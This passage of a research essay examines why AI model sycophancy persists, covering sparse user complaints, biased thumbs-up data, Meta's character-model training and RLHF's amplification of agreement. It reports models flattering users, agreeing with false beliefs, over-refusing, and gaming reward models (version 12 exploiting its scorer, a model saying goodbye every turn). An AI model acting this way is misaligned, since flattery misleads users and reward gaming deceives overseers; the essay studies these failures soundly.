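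An invented fact is a definite claim about something outside the conversation, so someone can disprove it by checking a library catalogue or asking a court clerk. Wrong answers in mathematics can also be disproved, and Chhetri and colleagues found 36,353 reviews complaining about them. In economists' terms, a made-up citation is a credence good, whose quality the user can't judge even after using it, until somebody looks it up. It then becomes an experience good, whose quality the user can judge after use. Undeserved praise for a business plan is seldom checked this way.

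Reporting an invented fact is probably also less embarrassing than reporting flattery, because the error is entirely the machine's, whereas complaining about flattery means admitting to having believed it. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's flattery, and felt foolish for having trusted it. No study here tests whether embarrassment keeps people from complaining, but that would be a natural reaction.

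Some complaints about hallucination may actually stem from sycophancy. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken belief that two medicines are safe together, and a pharmacist later corrects it. The user will probably report wrong information, without knowing that the assistant might have answered a neutral question differently. Surveys that sort complaints by what users describe would miss this, so the 2.9% figure probably undercounts false agreement.

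If complaints steer laboratories, the invented figures that persist along with flattery should therefore be mainly those that few people would check, like Sonnet 5's price for the water heaters. Laboratories have a strong reason to reduce inventions that users are likely to check, such as citations and quotations, but much less reason to deal with the others.

### Leaving without complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by complaining, which he called voice, or by no longer buying it, which he called exit. Complaining takes effort, but the company can learn from a complaint what is wrong, while it learns from a departure only that something is wrong. Customers complain more when they feel loyal to a company or have nowhere else to go. When leaving is easy, the customers who care most about quality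 may leave first, and the company loses the critics it could have learned most from.

Leaving an AI assistant is as easy as opening another browser tab, and 82.4% of active users in Awan and colleagues' survey had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. A survey of active users misses anyone who has given up, and Awan and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's long-standing users look satisfied partly because the dissatisfied ones have left. Some people who dislike refusals seem to have gone to Grok, whose 26 users in the survey rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it.

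Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured a small-scale version of exit, in which a user is refused and doesn't write again in that conversation. Because language models write with some randomness, the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this randomness to compare refused and answered users who should otherwise be much alike. Comparing all refused users with all the others would be misleading, because people who ask risky questions may behave differently anyway.

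Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5, the estimate was in the opposite direction, apparently because persistent users tried the refused request again. The conversations are mostly with older models, and Kireyev included only prompts that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. A user who leaves one conversation may also return the next day. The results therefore show that some people respond to a refusal by stopping, but not that refusals drive customers away for good. Complaint counts miss the people who stop, so they understate the harm of refusals as well as that of flattery.

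Some users who notice flattery adapt or leave instead of complaining. Noshin and colleagues found that adjusting prompts came up in about 8% of the discussions. They also found one user who had learned to skip the compliments, another who had moved to Grok and a third who had stopped using AI for anything personal. OpenAI has no way to notice the user who skips the compliments, because that user neither complains nor leaves.

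Laboratories can also tell more easily when a user has left over a refusal than over worthless praise. If a user stops writing after a refusal, the refusal is the last event in the record, so the laboratory can infer the likely cause without a complaint. A user who leaves because the assistant's praise turned out to be worthless may do so months after the misleading reply, with many pleasant conversations in between.

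## How missing complaints distort training on user feedback

A laboratory that trains an assistant to reduce complaints will reduce the failures that users report, which aren't necessarily the ones that do the most harm. The expected number of complaints about each kind of failure $k$ is again $N f_k n_k r_k$, the number of chats times the chances that the failure occurs, that the user notices it and that they then report it. The total harm is

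$$H_k = N f_k h_k,$$

where $h_k$ is the average harm from one such failure. Noticing and reporting appear only in the first formula. In practice noticing probably affects harm too, because people can ignore advice they know to be bad, so the failures that users miss may also do more harm each.

Suppose an update removes $a$ wrong refusals (R) and adds $b$ cases of unwarranted agreement (A). Complaints fall and harm rises at the same time when

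$$\frac{h_R}{h_A} < \frac{b}{a} < \frac{n_R r_R}{n_A r_A}.$$

The left side is how many times more harmful a wrong refusal is than a case of unwarranted agreement, and the right side is how many times more likely users are to report the refusal. If users reported failures in proportion to harm, the two sides would be equal, and no update of this kind could reduce complaints while increasing harm. The further apart the two sides are, the wider the range of updates that can do both.

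### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An assistant has 1,000,000 chats and wrongly refuses a request in 1% of them. Users notice 90% of these 10,000 refusals and report 2% of the ones they notice, which produces 180 complaints. In 5% of chats, the assistant also agrees with users when it shouldn't. Users notice only 10% of these 50,000 cases and report 1% of the ones they notice, which produces 50 complaints.

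The laboratory then releases an update that cuts wrong refusals by a fifth and raises unwarranted agreement by a fifth. Complaints fall from 230 to 204, while failures rise from 60,000 to 68,000. Anyone looking only at the complaints would think the assistant had improved by 11%.

The update may even have improved the assistant. It adds five cases of unwarranted agreement for each wrong refusal it removes, so total harm falls if a wrong refusal is more than five times as harmful. That could be true if the assistant had been refusing questions about overdoses and the unwarranted agreement were overpraise of poems. If the two failures are about equally harmful, the update increases total harm.

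The table shows what the same update would do under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Complaints before and after | Failures before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230 → 204 | 60,000 → 68,000 |
| Users report 2% of both kinds once they notice them | 280 → 264 | 60,000 → 68,000 |
| Users notice 40% of unwarranted agreement | 380 → 384 | 60,000 → 68,000 |
| Users notice 90% of both kinds | 630 → 684 | 60,000 → 68,000 |
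| Unwarranted agreement occurs in 0.5% of chats | 185 → 150 | 15,000 → 14,000 |

Making users equally willing to report both failures isn't enough to correct the complaint count, because they still don't notice most of the agreement. Once they notice more than 36% of it, complaints and failures move in the same direction. In the last row, agreement is so rare that a fifth more of it adds few failures, so complaints and failures both fall. The problem also disappears if the laboratory can reduce refusals without increasing agreement.

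Thumbs-up votes make the problem harder to fix. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2% of unwarranted agreement, 1% of ordinary good replies and no refusals. The original update turns 2,000 refusals into ordinary replies, which adds 20 votes, and 10,000 ordinary replies into unwarranted agreement, which adds 100 votes. If the laboratory subtracts complaints from thumbs-up votes, its score rises by 146, mostly because of the unwarranted agreement.

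The score would still improve by 116 if users noticed 40% of the agreement. It would fall only if they reported more than 1.56% of all unwarranted agreement, over fifteen times the original rate and close to the 1.8% for refusals. Getting people to report more flattery would therefore help much less if the laboratory also rewarded approval.

### How few users vote

Real users rarely press the buttons. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, from users who had agreed to share their logs, and found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. That is about seven times the rate of complaints in the invented example, although it covers every kind of fault. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Some of those users probably just wanted a second version, but many must have been unhappy with the first.

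Users of other products also rarely vote. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant and found votes on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. They think developers have little reason to interrupt their work to vote. Users of the scientific search tools in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) voted on fewer than 2% of the reports they received.

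People give feedback in their next message more often than through buttons, so these messages give a laboratory far more data. *WildFeedback* (2024) estimates that 12.8% of longer conversations in the WildChat collection contain such feedback, for example "thank you" or "revise it". Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. However, a user who believes undeserved praise is more likely to write "thank you".

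A low voting rate wouldn't matter much if voters and their votes were a random sample, since even 0.16% of 100 million sessions is 160,000 votes. But *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users in which daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Among the 78 respondents who had never given feedback, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could. The sample was mostly young and male and wasn't meant to represent all users, so it can't show how large the imbalance is among users overall.

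Cooper and Zafiroglu also noted that users couldn't change their feedback after submitting it. This is a particular problem for quiet failures. If the kiosk owner gives a thumbs-up to a response that praised the business plan and the kiosk later fails, the thumbs-up stays in the data.

The feedback form can also make some complaints hard to record. BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot Meta released in 2022, asked users for a reason whenever they gave a thumbs-down. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) lists the categories as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other, so a user who objected to flattery would have had to choose "other". People voted much more often on that site than on the newer products. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of its users voted at least once, and 19% of conversations contained a vote.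 Low participation therefore isn't inevitable, but more votes on a form like this wouldn't show a company how often its chatbot flatters people.

The best evidence on what users reward with their ratings comes from conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to look for chats that might distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions, such as chats where the assistant confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, chats with a moderate or severe risk of such effects had a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the average.

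Ratings were also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the user had acted on the assistant's advice, or taken on its values, and regretted it. We would expect this if people rate bad advice poorly only once they recognise it. But the classifier put users in the second group only if they expressed regret, so the low ratings partly follow from the definition. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

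A preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless didn't have the same bias as the voters. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited risky answers. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of risky ones. Broader preference data may therefore reduce the bias from user votes, though it didn't reverse that bias in this test.

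### How Meta turned reactions into scores

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail how a company tried to train on such votes. The team developed 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team was trying to get people to chat more, so some of its choices would make less sense for an assistant like ChatGPT, which is supposed to give accurate advice.

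Their main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies. They also trained smaller models to predict what a user would do after a reply, and tried five signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback.

For most signals, the predictor was a classifier that read the character's description, the conversation so far and the new reply, and produced a probability $p$ that the user would react in the given way. Training reduced the error

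$$L = -\left[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\right],$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user did react and 0 if they didn't. A thumbs-up predictor therefore learns to give a high $p$ to replies like those that earned a thumbs-up in the past.

For a thumbs-down predictor, $s$ is 0 when the user liked the reply, when they disliked it but didn't bother to vote, and when they believed something false. The predictor learns how likely a reply is to draw a complaint, and unless the laboratory corrects for unreported failures, a harmful reply that nobody reports counts the same as a good one. Rewarding an assistant for a low predicted chance of a thumbs-down would reward it for failing in ways that people don't report.

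Nie and colleagues used only the predictors for thumbs-up and continued conversation, because those gave the most consistent results. They dropped both signals in which users say something is wrong. Complaints could still influence the model, because the team revised its questions to annotators in response to online feedback.

The annotators always judged whether a reply was a false refusal and whether it was repetitive. Automatic tests also tracked preachiness, emoji, positive sentiment and several other features, but none of the main tests measured flattery or unwarranted agreement. On an internal test, false refusals fell from 19.6% of replies in the first version to 14.6% in the last. Positive sentiment rose from 47.3% to 63.0% by the eighth version, which the team treated as an improvement. This fits the hypothesis that companies work on the failures people can see. But companion characters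 are meant to be warm, so this example is weaker evidence about companies that sell advice.

### Four biases in the votes

Nie and colleagues found four biases that made the predictors unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. One came from delayed feedback, since users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and gave it later to the concrete answer. The predictor therefore scored long answers above questions. An assistant trained on these scores would be less likely to ask the kiosk owner about wages before giving an opinion on the plan.

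Users also tended to vote at the end of a chat, when people say thanks and goodnight, so the predictor gave credit to the friendly language that happened to be there. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT in April 2025, after an update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal.

The balance of positive and negative votes differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor of these votes could do well by recognising the kind of chat, without learning much about the quality of the reply. It could also rely too much on how satisfied the user had sounded earlier, so a poor reply after ten pleasant turns might still get a good score.

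Nie and colleagues don't say how large any of these biases was, but an earlier experiment at Meta gives some idea of the effect the friendly endings can have. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "love" reaction, a heart that users had given to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a model with different weights on this score, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version.

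| Weight on predicted love | Change in love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, mostly when the user's messages were unclear or contained no definite request. Both versions trained for love reactions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, perhaps because questions keep a conversation open and hearts tend to come at the end.

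The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. More votes of the same kind probably wouldn't fix the second problem, since people don't tend to reward a refusal just because it was justified. Han and colleagues tried filtering out some of this data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

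The experiment supports only part of the hypothesis. It shows that training on approval can make a model more cheerful while its helpfulness score falls by 16%. That score came from another reward model, though, and nobody measured unwarranted agreement. The rate of false refusals barely changed, from 14.9% to 14.6%, so there was no sign that agreement had replaced a large share of refusals the way it did in the invented example.

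### The failure of version 12

Version 12 of Meta's character model, from November 2024, shows what can happen when training pushes a reward score too high. The reward model scored the new version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public product, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. When Meta tried the version on users, the share who engaged was almost unchanged, but those who engaged used it 2.9% less.

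Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, which had become unreliable for replies unlike the ones it was trained on. They decided that later versions should win no more than 65% of these comparisons, and ideally about 60%. That limit is a rough guide at best, since versions 11 and 14 exceeded it, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and still did well with users. The difference between public and internal conversations seems to be a better warning sign. It was 27 percentage points for version 12, but only 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11.

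The team cites version 12 as one reason for not using the user predictors directly in reinforcement learning, but doesn't make clear whether it had trained version 12 that way. The failure is good evidence that a model can over-optimise a reward score, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up votes in particular.

Since then, Meta has used the predictors only to help rank candidate replies. Its models write several replies to the same user message, and the best one becomes a training example if it scores above a threshold. Because every candidate answers the same message, ranking should remove much of the bias from the type of use and from earlier turns. But it does little to reduce the other two biases, because a warm farewell could still outrank a useful question.

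Ranking also limits how far the model can move at once, because it only selects among replies that existing models already write. But small changes add up over many steps. Han and colleagues trained their model by picking the best of four replies over about 10,000 steps, and it still learned to say goodbye too often. Meta's later approach is probably safer mainly because it gives annotators' preferences more weight than users' reactions.

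### What A/B tests and retention add

A/B tests include people who never vote. Meta typically assigned 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one, at random, and compared a week of use. It measured engagement breadth, roughly the average share of days on which a user chatted, and engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who chatted at all. The percentage change in each was

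$$\text{Lift} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{average with the new version}}{\text{average with the old version}} - 1\right).$$

Random assignment allows the difference to be attributed to the new version, even if no user explains what was wrong. This is how Meta found that version 12 was disappointing after the reward model had scored it highly. Both measures matter because if a new version drove away people who chat only a little, depth could rise as only heavy users remained, but breadth would fall.

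It's hard to tell whether more use means a better assistant. Meta's predictor for continued conversation counts any message within ten minutes as a success, including an irritated attempt to get a proper answer. Hong and colleagues found thousands of repeated and rephrased requests, most of which would count as successes if users sent them within that time. Nam and colleagues found that conversations lasted about ten turns when developers sounded unhappy, six when they sounded happy and four when they sounded neutral.

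Tracking whether users continue a conversation does detect some obvious failures. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended right after a poor attempt to fix the problem. A user who has just received false praise has no such reason to stop, and may well send another message to discuss the next step.

Retention, the share of users who return after some period, avoids part of this problem because frustrated people may write a lot on one day and not come back. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A 10-percentage-point higher share of love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot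 are probably more inclined both to send love reactions and to return.

Retention may also reflect quality when users can check the answers. In the study of scientific search tools, users returned after 62.3% of the reports that an AI judge rated as high quality and 54.7% of those it rated as low quality. Clicking a link in a report also predicted return better than giving a thumbs-up did. A researcher who opens the cited papers can see whether they support the summary. If users could check AI advice in a similar way, laboratories that want to keep them would have more reason to make it accurate.

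Retention rarely reveals bad personal advice. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so retention would have rewarded the advice that left them less willing to apologise. Nam and colleagues point out that retention is also a lagging signal. A longer test might eventually show that people whose plans failed had stopped using the model, but by then most laboratories would have released several newer versions.

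## Why raters reward agreement even when nobody complains

An assistant trained on paid raters' comparisons of replies could become sycophantic even if the laboratory ignored every thumbs-down, cancelled subscription and angry article, because the raters might keep picking the agreeable reply. If this accounts for most sycophancy, complaint costs don't explain much of it.

Paid comparisons ensure that raters report a choice, but raters may still notice no more problems than users do. A rater who knows nothing about kiosks can't mark down the reply that praises the kiosk plan. The complaint hypothesis also starts with a failure to notice, so the two explanations overlap.

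### How choices become scores

Laboratories usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score $r$ and makes the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model outputs these scores. Developers adjust it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of $-\log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$ over the recorded pairs.

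Running the formula backwards gives the difference in scores that a given rate of preference $p$ implies:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If raters pick an agreeing reply over a correcting one 55% of the time, the agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher.

Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started. In the ideal case, a reply $y$ that the starting model wrote with probability $\pi_0(y)$ ends up with probability

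$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. If all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $(p/(1-p))^\beta$. At 55%, an assistant that used to agree with a mistaken user 20% of the time would do so 41% of the time with $\beta = 5$ and 65% of the time with $\beta = 10$. The numbers are invented, but they show how raters who lean towards agreement by only five points could produce an assistant that usually agrees.

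### What raters chose

Early evidence that raters lean this way comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic published in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs it hadn't seen, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

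Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so the 55% in the example above reflects a realistic bias.

Another experiment suggests that raters sometimes choose agreement because they miss the mistake. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers didn't necessarily hold the misconception, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

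The reward model behind Claude 2 had the same weakness. It scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and above a correction without one 95% of the time across all misconceptions. Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and unusually persuasive, so ordinary sycophantic replies would probably score lower. But a laboratory that trains hard against a reward model is also searching for replies that score unusually well.

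The 2023 analysis couldn't fully separate agreement with users who were right, which isn't a fault, from agreement with users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them by having an AI grader judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it, in HH-RLHF and two other datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

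| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the agreement that raters reward is therefore agreement with people who are right. A reward model could still learn to favour agreement in general, but the raters were more discerning than the overall figures suggest. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors strongly favoured replies that sided with a user who was in the wrong about a moral or personal matter. Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in their experiments on quarrels.

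Community Alignment shows that human comparisons don't have to favour agreement. Its developers wanted to capture a range of values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think its annotators may have seen their task as different from picking a favourite chatbot. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the annotators' instructions.

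Raters seem to reward a supportive tone more consistently than acceptance of a bad premise. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and less direct language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### Raters that are not people

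Many laboratories now use AI models to make some of the comparisons between replies. An AI judge has no feelings to flatter and always submits a rating, but it may favour agreement more than people do. In tests reported in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people and reward models trained on preference data each picked the more sycophantic reply about half the time, while general-purpose AI judges picked it about 75 to 85% of the time.

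*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer reward models, including the one then at the top of a standard ranking, and still found a bias towards sycophantic answers. A simple adjustment to the models' internal activity reduced their biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty, but was less effective against sycophancy.

The instructions for an AI judge can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the team then trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps, one with rules that favoured the quality and the other with rules that favoured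 its opposite.

All 20 copies trained to show a quality agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. But the researchers had searched for qualities that would have this effect. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rule can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often that happens in practice. Complaints about coldness might be one reason for a real laboratory to write a rule about supportiveness.

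### When training makes the bias larger

A lean in the ratings doesn't always make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the ideal case described above, training changes the rate of agreement by

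$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(A(y),\, e^{\beta r(y)}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r(y)}\right]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the replies that the starting model would write. In words, sycophancy rises when agreeing replies are over-represented among those with the highest rewards. Under light training, this comes down to whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the starting model never agrees with a false belief, there is nothing for training to amplify.

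Shapira and colleagues also traced the condition back to the raters. Each pair of one agreeing reply and one correcting reply has a log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the average of these log-odds is above zero, and the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the agreeing replies will have the higher average reward. The average can be below zero even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few agreeing replies that they almost always reject can pull it down.

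For example, suppose 90% of a model's agreeing replies are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatant flattery and beat it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, at −0.09. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by

$$0.9 \times 1.5^{\beta} + 0.1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{99}\right)^{\beta}.$$

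This is just below 1 when $\beta$ is under about 0.1, so very light training makes the model slightly less agreeable. It is 1.35 when $\beta = 1$ and 6.8 when $\beta = 5$. Harder training first eliminates blatant flattery, then mostly favours the plausible kind. Raters who punish obvious flattery could therefore still produce a more sycophantic assistant, whose flattery is harder to notice.

The team tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct them. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies. A prompt had a positive "reward tilt" if the agreeing replies scored higher on average. About 30 to 40% of prompts did, so the rewards favoured correction on most of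 them.

The tilt predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. The researchers had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the others. This test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the replies, but it shows that the tilt carries over to replies from a different model. A version of Llama 3 trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version it came from.

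The instructions may have affected the style of the replies as well as their content, so some of the tilt toward agreement could reflect a preference for encouraging language. The reward models were also small, with at most seven billion parameters, and commercial ones may do better.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people tend to favour answers that match their own mistakes. The large margin for wrong moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this idea, but nobody has tested it by giving the same replies to prompt writers and independent raters. If it is right, ratings from a product's own users would be more biased than ratings from independent workers, even if every user voted.

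### Following sycophancy through training

Yang and colleagues found that three small open models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. If human preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should start low and rise during preference training, and their results mostly didn't fit that pattern. They also measured internal activity associated with sycophancy as the models processed their training data. Preferred replies produced more of it than rejected ones in all three model families, as the preference explanation predicts. But the fine-tuning data produced about as much per example, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples.

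People disagree about where sycophancy begins partly because they treat two behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models with about seven or eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even base models, which had only been pre-trained, moved towards B. They moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from someone described as usually wrong.

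The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test behaved differently when the user challenged an answer they had already given. They mostly kept their answers after the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, and this increase had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made the Tülu 3 model less likely to give way and the OLMo 2 model more likely to.

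In a larger study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found the same inconsistency. They tested 741 versions from 30 lines of open models on moral questions. They supplied each model's first verdict, then measured how much more often the model changed that verdict under pressure than after a neutral message. Most lines already gave way before post-training, which then raised the rate in some and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 percentage points. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, as its developers began mixing instruction examples into the later part of pre-training.

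Preference training mattered more for which questions a model gave way on. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, Huang and Cai could predict most of the pattern of questions the final model gave way on from the version that had just finished preference training, but much less of it from a model trained differently from the same base. A model's average score can therefore stay about the same while the questions it gets wrong under pressure change.

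In one clear case, preference training made a model much more sycophantic, but the training involved hardly any human preference. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 7B gave up correct answers under pushback 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. For about half of the preference pairs, the developers had simply treated a large model's reply as better than a small model's, and the large model happened to give way 22.5 times as often.

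The rate was 35% when Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, and 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies won. They found no overt examples of sycophantic agreement in the data, and only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. The bias seems to have come from slight differences between the two models' replies, spread over many ordinary conversations, so a rater could read every pair and find nothing to object to.

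Yang and colleagues measured the same stage of OLMo 3 and found a rise of only 3.3 points on their pushback test. The tests aren't equivalent, because theirs used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations. The fine-tuned model also already gave way 60.5% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

Sycophancy can also rise without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph about the user before a question, as an assistant with a memory feature might. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement in every model. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were artificial, so the effect on real users could be larger or smaller.

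### Testing the two explanations

If preferences alone cause sycophancy, it should appear in models whose developers had no user complaints to respond to. Many of the open models above are very sycophantic, though none were trained on complaints from a live product. Complaint costs therefore can't be a necessary cause.

The same results also suggest that human preferences aren't the only cause. Base models defer to users before any preference training, and OLMo 3 became more sycophantic by learning from pairs that no person had ranked. Complaints may also have affected the open models indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that much of these models' fine-tuning data came from advanced models that had already been through preference training. If complaints made those advanced models more agreeable, the open models could have inherited that agreeableness. The choices in HH-RLHF are better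 evidence of human preference, because crowdworkers made them before ChatGPT had users who could complain.

If complaint costs also matter, we would expect laboratories to change their behavioural targets after a public backlash, in the direction the complaints favour, even if raters' tastes stay the same. None of these studies tests this, because they compare datasets, rewards or stages of training and don't vary the number of complaints. A good test would compare one laboratory's written rules, reward weights and release tests before and after a backlash.

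Even then, the causes would be hard to separate, because a laboratory can respond to complaints by changing what it asks its raters, as Meta did with its AI characters. The new preference data would then partly reflect the complaints. The kind of sycophancy that changes might be more revealing. Complaints should reduce compliments more than false agreement, which users often can't see. Preferences alone wouldn't explain a sudden drop in compliments after a week of bad press.

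Both causes can act together, and in the simplest case their effects on the reward add up. In the earlier example, the assistant agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, with $\beta = 5$. Suppose its laboratory also lowers the reward for replies that are likely to draw complaints, and that corrections draw more complaints because some users find them preachy. The "complaint gap" in this invented example is the resulting reward advantage for agreement.

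| Raters' reward gap in favour of agreement | Complaint gap in favour of agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0 | 41% |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 65% |
| −0.1 | 0 | 13% |
| −0.1 | +0.2 | 29% |

In the last two rows, raters slightly prefer corrections, as the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' test did on most prompts. Training on ratings alone would make the assistant less sycophantic, but adding the complaints makes it more sycophantic than it was before training. Complaints about flattery would reduce sycophancy. Enough of them to make the complaint gap −0.2 would cancel out a rater gap of +0.2, and the assistant would still agree 20% of the time.

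## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

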